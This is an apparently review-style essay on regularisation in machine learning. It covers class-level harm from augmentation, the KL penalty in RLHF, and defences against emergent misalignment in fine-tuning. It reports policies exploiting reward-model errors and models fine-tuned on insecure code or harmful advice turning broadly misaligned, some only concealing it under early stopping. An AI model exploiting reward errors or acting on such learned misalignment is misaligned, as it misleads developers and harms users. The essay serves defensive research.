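An earlier study, *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021), found no pattern among the classes that cropping harmed. One of the worst affected was "maillot", a type of swimsuit, which lost 21 points. ImageNet has another class called "maillot, tank suit", and people can barely tell the two apart.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, showed that ambiguous labels account for much of the apparent harm from augmentation. They rescored ResNet-50 models using newer annotations that accept several correct labels for an image. On the 50 classes with the largest drops in accuracy, the average drop shrank from 5 points to 1. The strongest cropping greatly reduced accuracy on "barn spider" under the original labels but gave the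 highest accuracy under the new ones.

Some real errors remained. The researchers examined the classes with the largest drops under either set of labels, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable. Stronger cropping made some confusions between classes worse, and the researchers sorted these into four types.

| Relation between the classes | Example | Share of confusions |
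|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct | Violin and cello | 53% |
| Often in the same photo | Academic gown and mortarboard | 21% |
| Nearly identical in meaning | Sunglass and sunglasses | 16% |
| Unrelated | Bath towel and pillow | 10% |

In their explanation, cropping makes the training images of different classes overlap. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". The model then learns to label wheels as cars, and accuracy on the "wheel" class falls. This explains why it didn't help to stop cropping the wheel images, since the misleading examples were crops of cars.

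Kirichenko and colleagues therefore looked for classes that the model wrongly predicted more often as cropping became stronger. For up to 50 of these, they chose the crop limit that gave the fewest errors, counting both wrong predictions of the class and missed examples of it. All other classes kept the 8% limit. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 |
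|---|---|---|---|
| 8% limit for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| 60% limit for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| No cropping of harmed classes | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Adjusted limit for 50 overpredicted classes | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

The targeted policy recovered nearly half of the difference between strong and mild cropping on the harmed classes, while average accuracy fell by 0.1 points. This is stronger evidence for the overlap explanation than the list of confusions, because the policy changed the suspected cause and the harmed classes improved. The same approach raised a vision transformer's accuracy on the harmed classes by about 3 points. Finding the overpredicted classes requires results for each class from runs with different crop limits.

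### Other regularisers with uneven effects

Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, also affects classes unevenly. In *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2023) found that it raised one network's accuracy on 76 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and lowered it on 24. Accuracy rose 7.3 points on "beetle" and fell 6.7 on "dolphin". Leaving a random 40% of training batches unblended reduced the number of harmed classes to 18 and slightly improved average accuracy. Some small losses probably reflect random variation, since each class has only 100 test images.

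The overlap explanation doesn't extend to weight decay, which leaves the images and labels unchanged. Balestriero and colleagues found that stronger decay also improved some ImageNet classes and harmed others. At 99% confidence, they ruled out an improvement for 15.3% of classes with ResNet-50 and 63.9% with ConvNeXt-Tiny. The ConvNeXt-Tiny figure is so high that decay may have been unhelpful in that network overall. It isn't known why decay harms particular classes.

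Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, argue that the general problem is maximising average accuracy, which allows a loss on one class whenever others gain more. Their method gives more weight during training to classes with low accuracy, and can reduce the harm without identifying its cause. It made accuracy more even across classes on six datasets, with little effect on the average.

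These class-level experiments all used images. The nearest parallel in language models is Pinto and colleagues' finding that loss on rare tokens is higher with weight decay. Rarity can't explain most of the ImageNet results, though, because about 90% of ImageNet's classes have the same number of training images.

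## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

The KL penalty keeps a model's output probabilities near those of a reference model, whereas weight decay acts on the model's weights and label smoothing on its training targets. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make errors, and developers use the penalty to limit how far training can exploit these errors. Some developers also add a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, which the next section covers.

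### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the trained model's distribution over answers, called its policy. The reference model's distribution is π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the sum, over all possible answers y, of

π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The policy that maximises the objective has an exact formula:

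π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

R(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula for π* into KL(π ‖ π*) gives the original objective divided by −β, plus a constant. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as minimising the divergence from π*. This divergence is zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference" in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

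Z cancels out in a comparison of two answers, a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Suppose a question has two good answers, and the reference model gives the first 99 times as often as the second. If both earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1 for any β.

Now suppose the rarer answer's reward is 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of 2.7, but the common answer is still about 36 times as likely. With β = 0.01, its odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which makes the rarer answer about 222 times as likely as the common one. The two answers are equally likely when β is about 0.022.

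### Does the objective cause mode collapse?

After reinforcement learning, language models often give less varied answers. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model produces only one of several good answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL-regularised objective itself causes this collapse, even with perfect optimisation and unlimited computing power.

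They give two reasons, and the example above illustrates both. First, when rewards differ slightly and β is small, the highest-scoring answer gets almost all the probability. At β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of about 10⁴³. Second, when rewards are equal, the rarer answer stays just as rare relative to the common one, however low β is. Equal rewards are normal in maths and coding, where a program often gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0.

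GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 with equal probability. Either number earned a reward of 1. Across a range of β values and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model already preferred.

The formula doesn't fully explain this result. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds, so a model that started with some preference for 1 should still output 2 sometimes. The formula also can't explain any run that settled on 2. Something in the training process must have added to the collapse.

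The proposed remedy changes the rewards. Among the answers above a quality threshold, it picks the one most likely under the reference model and gives each of the others a bonus of β × log(p/q), where p is the reference probability of the most likely answer and q is that of the answer receiving the bonus. In the 99-to-1 example with equal rewards and β = 0.1, the rarer answer gets an extra 0.46, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many of the runs learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often. The benefit was less clear in open-ended chat, where one measure of variety improved but another, based on meaning, did not.

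Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that the penalty preserves diversity. They trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a random network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for any valid route. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, but it gave fewer and fewer different routes, until it gave only one per problem. Its accuracy on new problems then fell too. With the penalty, it kept many different routes but made more mistakes in training, and a stronger penalty increased both effects.

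They also prove that, without a penalty, the answers of a model that has stopped making mistakes still tend to become less diverse. Each update raises the probability of the correct answers that the model happens to generate, so it generates them more often and later updates reinforce them again. All mixtures of correct answers earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the model back towards variety.

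The two papers agree on the formula for the optimum, but GX-Chen and colleagues compare it with an even mixture of all good answers, while Wang and colleagues compare penalised training with unpenalised training. In the 99-to-1 example with equal rewards, the penalty favours keeping the rarer answer at 1%, which is better than losing it but far from the 50% of an even mixture. This is why Wang and colleagues require the base model to be reasonably capable. If the base model gives a good answer very rarely, the penalty helps to stop that answer from disappearing but also prevents it from becoming common.

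*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not remove. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Without a KL penalty, this makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so two equally good answers would be equally likely.

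The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse", meaning that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. Suppose an answer that is rare under the reference model earns 0.1 more reward than the common answer, and the penalty's coefficient β is 0.001. The common answer's probability is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴², which satisfies the theorem but is too small for any user ever to see that answer.

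### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty described so far is the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), swaps the two distributions and averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. If a model completely drops the rarer answer in the 99-to-1 example, the forward KL is infinite, but the reverse KL is only 0.01. With β = 0.1, the reverse penalty for dropping the answer is therefore just 0.001 units of reward.

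For this reason, textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues argue that these labels can mislead in reinforcement learning. They come from problems such as fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks, where the curve can't match both. A language model can represent many peaks, so what matters more is which distribution the objective rewards most. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

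π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. With equal rewards, the odds again stay at 99 to 1. The table shows the odds when the rarer answer earns 0.1 more.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 to 1 for the common answer | 89 to 1 for the common answer |
| 0.1 | 36 to 1 for the common answer | 9 to 1 for the common answer |
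| 0.01 | 222 to 1 for the rarer answer | 9 to 1 for the rarer answer |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴¹ to 1 for the rarer answer | 100 to 1 for the rarer answer |

The forward penalty is much less extreme at low β, but it still lets one answer dominate.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found a large practical difference between the two. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using problems from the Bird dataset, and tested it on Bird, on a second SQL dataset called Spider, and on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in at least one of several attempts (16 for SQL and between 8 and 64 for the maths tests).

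| Training | Bird | Spider | Maths average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No KL penalty | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On Bird, both penalties preserved some of the variety that unpenalised training lost. On maths, the reverse penalty did worse than no penalty, while the forward penalty kept the model's original performance. The formulas for the optimum can't predict the maths results, because training applied the penalties only to SQL prompts, which didn't directly constrain the model's answers to maths questions.

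These runs differed in more than the direction of the KL. The forward penalty applied only to problems that the original model solved in at least six of eight attempts, and it used correct answers that the model had given. In effect, training taught the model to keep giving its original correct answers on those problems while optimising reward on the others. This may explain some of the benefit.

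Reverse KL was also not always harmful. When Li and colleagues trained and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths, the average score was 67.7 without a penalty, 68.0 with reverse KL and 70.4 with forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths, and suggests that forward KL kept the model's outputs more random than was useful.

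### Heavy-tailed reward error

The penalty was originally meant to protect against errors in the reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the measured reward into an answer's true value and an error, and prove that the penalty can fail to give this protection if the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than e^(−kt) for every k > 0, which makes extreme values more likely than under a normal distribution.

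If the reference model's measured rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time but occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high reward.

The table shows how this works for a policy that gives answers scoring above t with probability 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average reward. The reference model gives such answers with probability e^(−t) in the light-tailed case and e^(−√t) in the heavy-tailed case.

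| Score t | Probability in the new policy | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 | 0.031 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10.0 | 0.0031 |

The extra reward always requires a KL divergence of about 10 when the tail is light, but with a heavy tail the policy can achieve it at an arbitrarily small KL divergence by producing rarer and more extreme answers.

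If the error in the measured reward is heavy-tailed but the true value is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference model approaches zero can't gain any true value over that model, even as its measured reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

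The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and KL are more likely to both keep growing, which could still improve the true value. They worry more about training that holds KL near a fixed target, because a policy can then earn more measured reward by making its rare errors more extreme, possibly while its ordinary answers get worse. According to Lambert, the first RLHF experiments on language models held KL near a target by raising β when KL was above it and lowering β when KL was below.

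Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. They acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

They then measured the rewards from two existing reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic test, Starling's scores also looked light-tailed.

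Random samples can miss rare extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL of about 13, whereas in the catastrophic case a small KL allows a large gain in reward. However, both reward models are small by current standards, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

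One way to prevent the problem is to limit the reward itself. Another is to replace KL with a divergence that penalises rare extremes more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Rényi divergence. Its order-2 version is the logarithm of the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all answers. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table, it is about 22, 298 and 3,135, so the penalty rises as the answers become more extreme, while the KL falls.

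The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the reward a policy can gain when the reward's tail belongs to a family of heavy tails that includes e^(−√t). In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences chosen to attack the reward model, the Rényi penalty kept measured reward closer to a more trusted reward than KL did. These tests show that the method can help when the problem exists. The paper cites Kwa and colleagues for heavy tails in RLHF reward scores, but the measurements by Kwa and colleagues mostly pointed to light tails.

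### Estimating the penalty

Computing the exact KL would mean summing over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from answers the trained model generates. For each generated token, let r be the reference model's probability for that token divided by the trained model's. The simplest estimator, K1, is −log r. A common alternative, K3, is r − 1 − log r, which is never negative and usually varies less.

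Both estimators give the right KL on average. If the trained model gives the two answers from the 99-to-1 example equally often, and each answer counts as one token, K1 is −0.68 for the common answer and 3.91 for the rarer one, while K3 is 0.30 and 2.93. Both average 1.61, the true reverse KL.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* that an estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. A change in the weights affects the average KL estimate by changing both the estimate for a given answer and how often the model gives that answer. The software accounts only for the first effect if developers add the estimate to the loss, and only for the second if they subtract it from the reward. For K1, the first effect averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient, while adding it to the loss adds noise but no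 penalty on average.

The next table shows the average gradient of each version in the two-answer example, before multiplying by β. The penalty makes the rarer answer less likely where the number is positive and more likely where it is negative. The reference model gives this answer 1% of the time, so a correct penalty should have a positive gradient when the trained model gives it 50% of the time and a negative one at 0.1%. The last column shows what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models.

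| Version | Rarer answer at 50% | Rarer answer at 0.1% | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | 1.15 | −0.0023 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.66 | 0.0067 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 0.49 | −0.0090 | Stable |

K3 in the reward has the wrong sign at 0.1%. Because K3 is never negative, the model loses reward for giving the rarer answer even when it already gives that answer too rarely, so it gives it even less often. This may partly explain the collapse, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the method's large bias and variance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* makes a similar point, that K3 can only act as a penalty.

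Using K3 in the loss gives the right sign at both points, but the gradient is that of the per-token forward KL, not the reverse KL. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses this version. Developers who use it may think they are penalising the reverse KL when their penalty is closer to the forward KL.

To see whether this affects results, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with the two stable versions. They tested both models on maths and on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were outside the training task. With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward gave higher scores than K3 in the loss on every test. The average relative improvement was 6.21% on maths and 19.06% on science for Qwen, and 15.94% on maths and 3.65% on science for Llama. A larger β lowered both models' scores.

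A further experiment supports the view that the gradient is responsible. Adding an estimator to both the reward and the loss accounts for both effects and gives the correct gradient, even with K3. In Qwen, adding K3 to both worked better than adding it to the loss alone, and gave the best results of all on the science tests.

It isn't known why the correct gradient improves results outside the training task. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward produced less random outputs, while K3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference model in forward KL, but they say neither directly explains the difference. Their results also seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found an advantage for forward KL. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, which rewards variety, while Shah and colleagues measured average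 accuracy.

All of this assumes that the model trains on answers it has just generated. In large training runs, the answers often come from a slightly older copy of the model, and then none of the four versions gives the correct gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how to reweight the answers to correct for this in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, training on older answers was unstable without a penalty, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each stabilised it, even without this correction.

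### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers now leave the penalty out. Lambert lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those trained without a KL penalty towards a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that Lambert helped to develop, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version used β = 0. Lambert argues that the penalty is less necessary because rewards from automatic checks are harder to exploit than those from a reward model. In long, multi-step tasks, the gap between the model in training and the copy that generates its answers is a more pressing problem, and newer methods limit that gap instead.

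Setting β to zero removes the explicit regulariser but leaves an implicit one. According to Lambert, Shenfeld and colleagues found that when several policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach one with a small KL from the original model. They attribute this to training on the model's own answers, which it must already be able to produce. They also found that a model's KL from the original, measured on the new task, predicted very well how much it forgot about earlier tasks.

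## Penalties and early stopping against emergent misalignment

Developers can also add a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning to stop a model from losing good behaviour it already has. This matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer might upload a narrow dataset that causes emergent misalignment. The company needs to prevent broad harm while still letting customers teach the model new things. Researchers have tried adding penalties, changing the training data, and stopping training sooner.

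### Five interventions on four harmful datasets

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on four datasets. One was the insecure code from the original EM experiment. The other three contained subtly harmful answers to innocent questions about law, medicine and security. They trained on 5,400 examples from each dataset and compared five interventions:

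- A KL penalty towards the original model, computed on the training text, with a weight λ of 0.1.
- A feature-space penalty, called LDIFS, on the squared distance between the two models' internal activations.
- Preventative steering, which adds a persona vector for evil (a direction in the activations associated with that trait) during training only.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to be evil in its instructions during training only.
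- Interleaving, which mixes harmless examples into the harmful data. The standard amount was 5% extra, or about 270 examples.

To measure broad misalignment, they asked each model 24 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also measured how often the model gave harmful answers to new questions from its training domain. A good intervention should leave this narrow behaviour in place, because one that blocked all learning would also prevent broad misalignment.

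The table averages the results over the four datasets, in per cent. "Selected" interleaving uses safe examples chosen by a method described below.

| Intervention | Broad harm, 7B | Incoherent, 7B | Narrow harm, 7B | Broad harm, 32B | Narrow harm, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| Feature-space penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | – | – |
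| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

Steering and the KL penalty prevented most of the broad harm and kept answers coherent, but they also suppressed much of the narrow behaviour. Interleaving preserved the narrow behaviour. The feature-space penalty had almost no effect at any strength tried, but the strongest was only 1.0, so a larger value might work.

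The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. Without intervention, the 7B model gave misaligned answers only 4% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 20% to 26% for the other datasets. Steering barely changed the narrow coding behaviour but cut harmful legal answers from 22.7% to 3.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

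### Why the KL penalty blocks unfamiliar tasks

To test whether models could still learn a harmless task, Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems in which the symbols change meaning. In one version, + means multiply and × means add. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three altered versions from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. With each of the other interventions, the model learned about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

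The penalty depends on how unlikely the new behaviour was under the original model, whether or not that behaviour is harmful. Suppose the model chooses between a familiar answer and a new one. The original model gives the new answer probability q, and the trained model gives it p. Fine-tuning with a reverse KL penalty minimises −log p + λ × KL, and at the minimum

p × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))] = 1/λ

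With λ = 0.1, a new answer with a starting probability of 1% ends above 99%. One that started at one in a million ends at about 69%, and one that started at one in a trillion ends at 37%, so the model still prefers the old answer. Errors also accumulate across steps, so at 69% per step, the model gets a problem with three such steps right about a third of the time.

This calculation doesn't fully account for a score of zero. The original model may have given the new answers a probability far below one in a million, or the penalty may have otherwise interfered with learning. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.03, the answer that started at one in a million would end with a probability close to 100%. But at that strength, the 7B model still gave broadly misaligned answers 10% to 18% of the time after training on the medical, security and legal data.

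Some unfamiliar tasks don't cause this problem. On reading comprehension in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 44.6%. The answers are phrases from a supplied passage, so the original model may have given the right words a reasonable probability even though it never matched the expected answer exactly. Steering scored highest, at 48.8%, and its advantage persisted over five runs. Kaczér and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that steering may reduce overfitting.

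Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with steering at the strength used in the main experiments, accuracy fell to 38%. A KL penalty of 0.1 gave 88%, and inoculation and interleaving did no harm. A company that used steering in every customer's training job could therefore ruin some harmless ones.

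### Choosing safe data by the gap in loss

Random safe examples reduced broad misalignment, but adding more of them made the 7B model less coherent. With 20% extra data, 29.6% of its answers to the general questions were incoherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore looked for examples that would reduce misalignment more effectively in smaller numbers.

They started with a large set of harmless questions and answers. For each answer, they measured the average loss per token under the original, aligned model and under several models that they had deliberately misaligned. They then ranked the examples by

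(misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops examples with an unusually low aligned loss from dominating the ranking. If the aligned loss is 0.5 and the misaligned loss is 0.8, the score is about 0.6. If the losses are 2.0 and 2.3, the gap is the same but the score is only 0.15.

A high score means that a misaligned model predicts the answer much worse than an aligned one. Once such examples are in the training data, becoming generally harmful raises the training loss. The added data therefore distinguishes between two solutions that the harmful examples alone could not distinguish, much as examples with the spurious feature reversed would in the two-feature problem.

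Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, which made the model less coherent on ordinary questions. Filtering out answers that began with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" fixed most of this. With 20% extra data chosen this way, incoherence was 12.8%. The misaligned models used for scoring had never trained on the dataset under test, so a company wouldn't need to know in advance which harmful data a customer might upload.

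The case for selection is weaker at 32B. With 5% extra data, selected examples did only slightly better than random ones, and selection without the refusal filter did worse than random, at 11.3% broad misalignment. With 50% extra data, filtered selection reduced broad misalignment to 0.3%, compared with 1.0% for random examples.

According to Anna Soligo and colleagues, as summarised by Kaczér and colleagues, training favours broad harm because becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming narrowly misaligned, and gives a more stable solution. This resembles gradient descent in the two-feature problem, which reaches the perfect fit nearest its starting point. By the same summary, protection from a KL penalty is fragile, because a little further training without the penalty is enough to make the misalignment general.

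### Stopping before misalignment appears

Early stopping requires no penalty or extra data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested it in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. A model counted as emergently misaligned only if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code on 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would".

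GPT-4o showed the effect. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both random seeds, and three more showed it with one. For each of these seven affected open-model runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest saved checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the secure-code copy.

| Model | Seeds affected | Last safe step (of 40) | Insecure coding learned |
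|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Both | 8 and 8 | 93.3% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | Both | 24 and 12 | 96.6% and 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | One | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | One | 36 | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | One | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, the safe checkpoint had at least 90% of the final model's skill at writing insecure code. The DeepSeek-V3.1 runs are the most persuasive, because the model had learned nearly the whole task by step 8 and its alignment then fell sharply. The evidence is weaker where the safe checkpoint came near the end of training. A difference can be real without being statistically significant, and choosing the latest checkpoint with no significant difference favours those where chance made the difference look small.

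OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of its default instead of stopping early. The alignment gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

Early stopping didn't work for medical data. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became misaligned on the sentence test. On average, this happened after only 39% of the fall in training loss, and no safe checkpoint had reached 90% of that fall. This may be partly because the test covers harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study that tracked misaligned traits through fine-tuning, also found that in a 7B model trained on medical data, hallucination (making things up)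 rose early in training, before other misaligned behaviour. A developer who waits for malicious answers may therefore stop too late to prevent hallucination.

A checkpoint that appears safe can also have misalignment that a prompt brings out. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the early-stopped models with harmful instructions, such as telling them to be evil. Under the three most harmful kinds of instruction, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, almost as often as the fully trained model (52% to 53%) and far more often than the secure-code copy (21% to 27%). By contrast, when told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code copy's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%. Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek-V3.1 but mainly concealed it in Qwen3-235B.

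### Learning-rate schedules

If early stopping works by ending training at the right moment, a different learning-rate schedule might lead to a solution that fits the data just as well without the broad harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 different schedules, according to the abstract. Some lowered the learning rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

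They searched for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss was also better aligned. The largest alignment advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on the usual 24 questions, but it shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points on sets of 200 or more, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. Runs with lower training loss were generally less aligned, and no schedule was a clear exception.

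This is consistent with the early-stopping result. Schreiber and Goldstein measured how often a model wrote insecure code, a rate that can level off while the training loss is still falling. A model stopped at step 8 may therefore do the task almost as well as the final model but have a higher loss. Early stopping gives up some fit for better alignment, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked for better alignment without losing any fit. Their data also consisted of harmful advice, which resembles the medical data on which early stopping failed.

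### Misalignment that returns with longer training

Kaczér and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data, which can't show whether an intervention keeps working with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested a more targeted penalty for longer. They examined one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, and found 20 features that could cause misaligned answers in the original model or reduce them in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, the penalty applied only when these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model.

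When models were trained for one pass through the data, a suitable penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93% across six kinds of harmful training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a better trade-off than with a KL penalty, preventative steering or inoculation prompting.

Training for more passes gradually brought misalignment back, even with strong penalties. The researchers first tested whether later layers, which the penalty doesn't reach, were responsible, but freezing those layers didn't stop the return. When they replaced the trained model's activations at the penalised layer with the original model's while it wrote its answers, the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, probably in features outside the chosen 20. A new search found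 more such features, and penalising them as well kept misalignment lower.

The result suggests that a penalty on selected features can delay broad misalignment without making it fit the training data any worse. If other features can produce the same behaviour and also lower the training loss, the model may learn to use them with longer training. Safe examples might prevent misalignment for longer because misaligned behaviour on them raises the loss, whichever features produce it, but nobody appears to have compared the two methods over many passes through the data.

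### LoRA as an unnoticed regulariser

All the open-model experiments described so far in this section used LoRA, most of them at rank 32. LoRA limits the rank of the weight change, which could affect whether a model learns a narrow or a broad behaviour, but few researchers have varied this limit.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same insecure code with each method. Over four seeds, the LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the fully fine-tuned ones 0.3%, about the same as after training on secure code. One of the four LoRA runs showed no clear effect, but an additional fifth run did.

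They also varied the rank in single runs. Models trained on code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, so the last column counts only answers in prose.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

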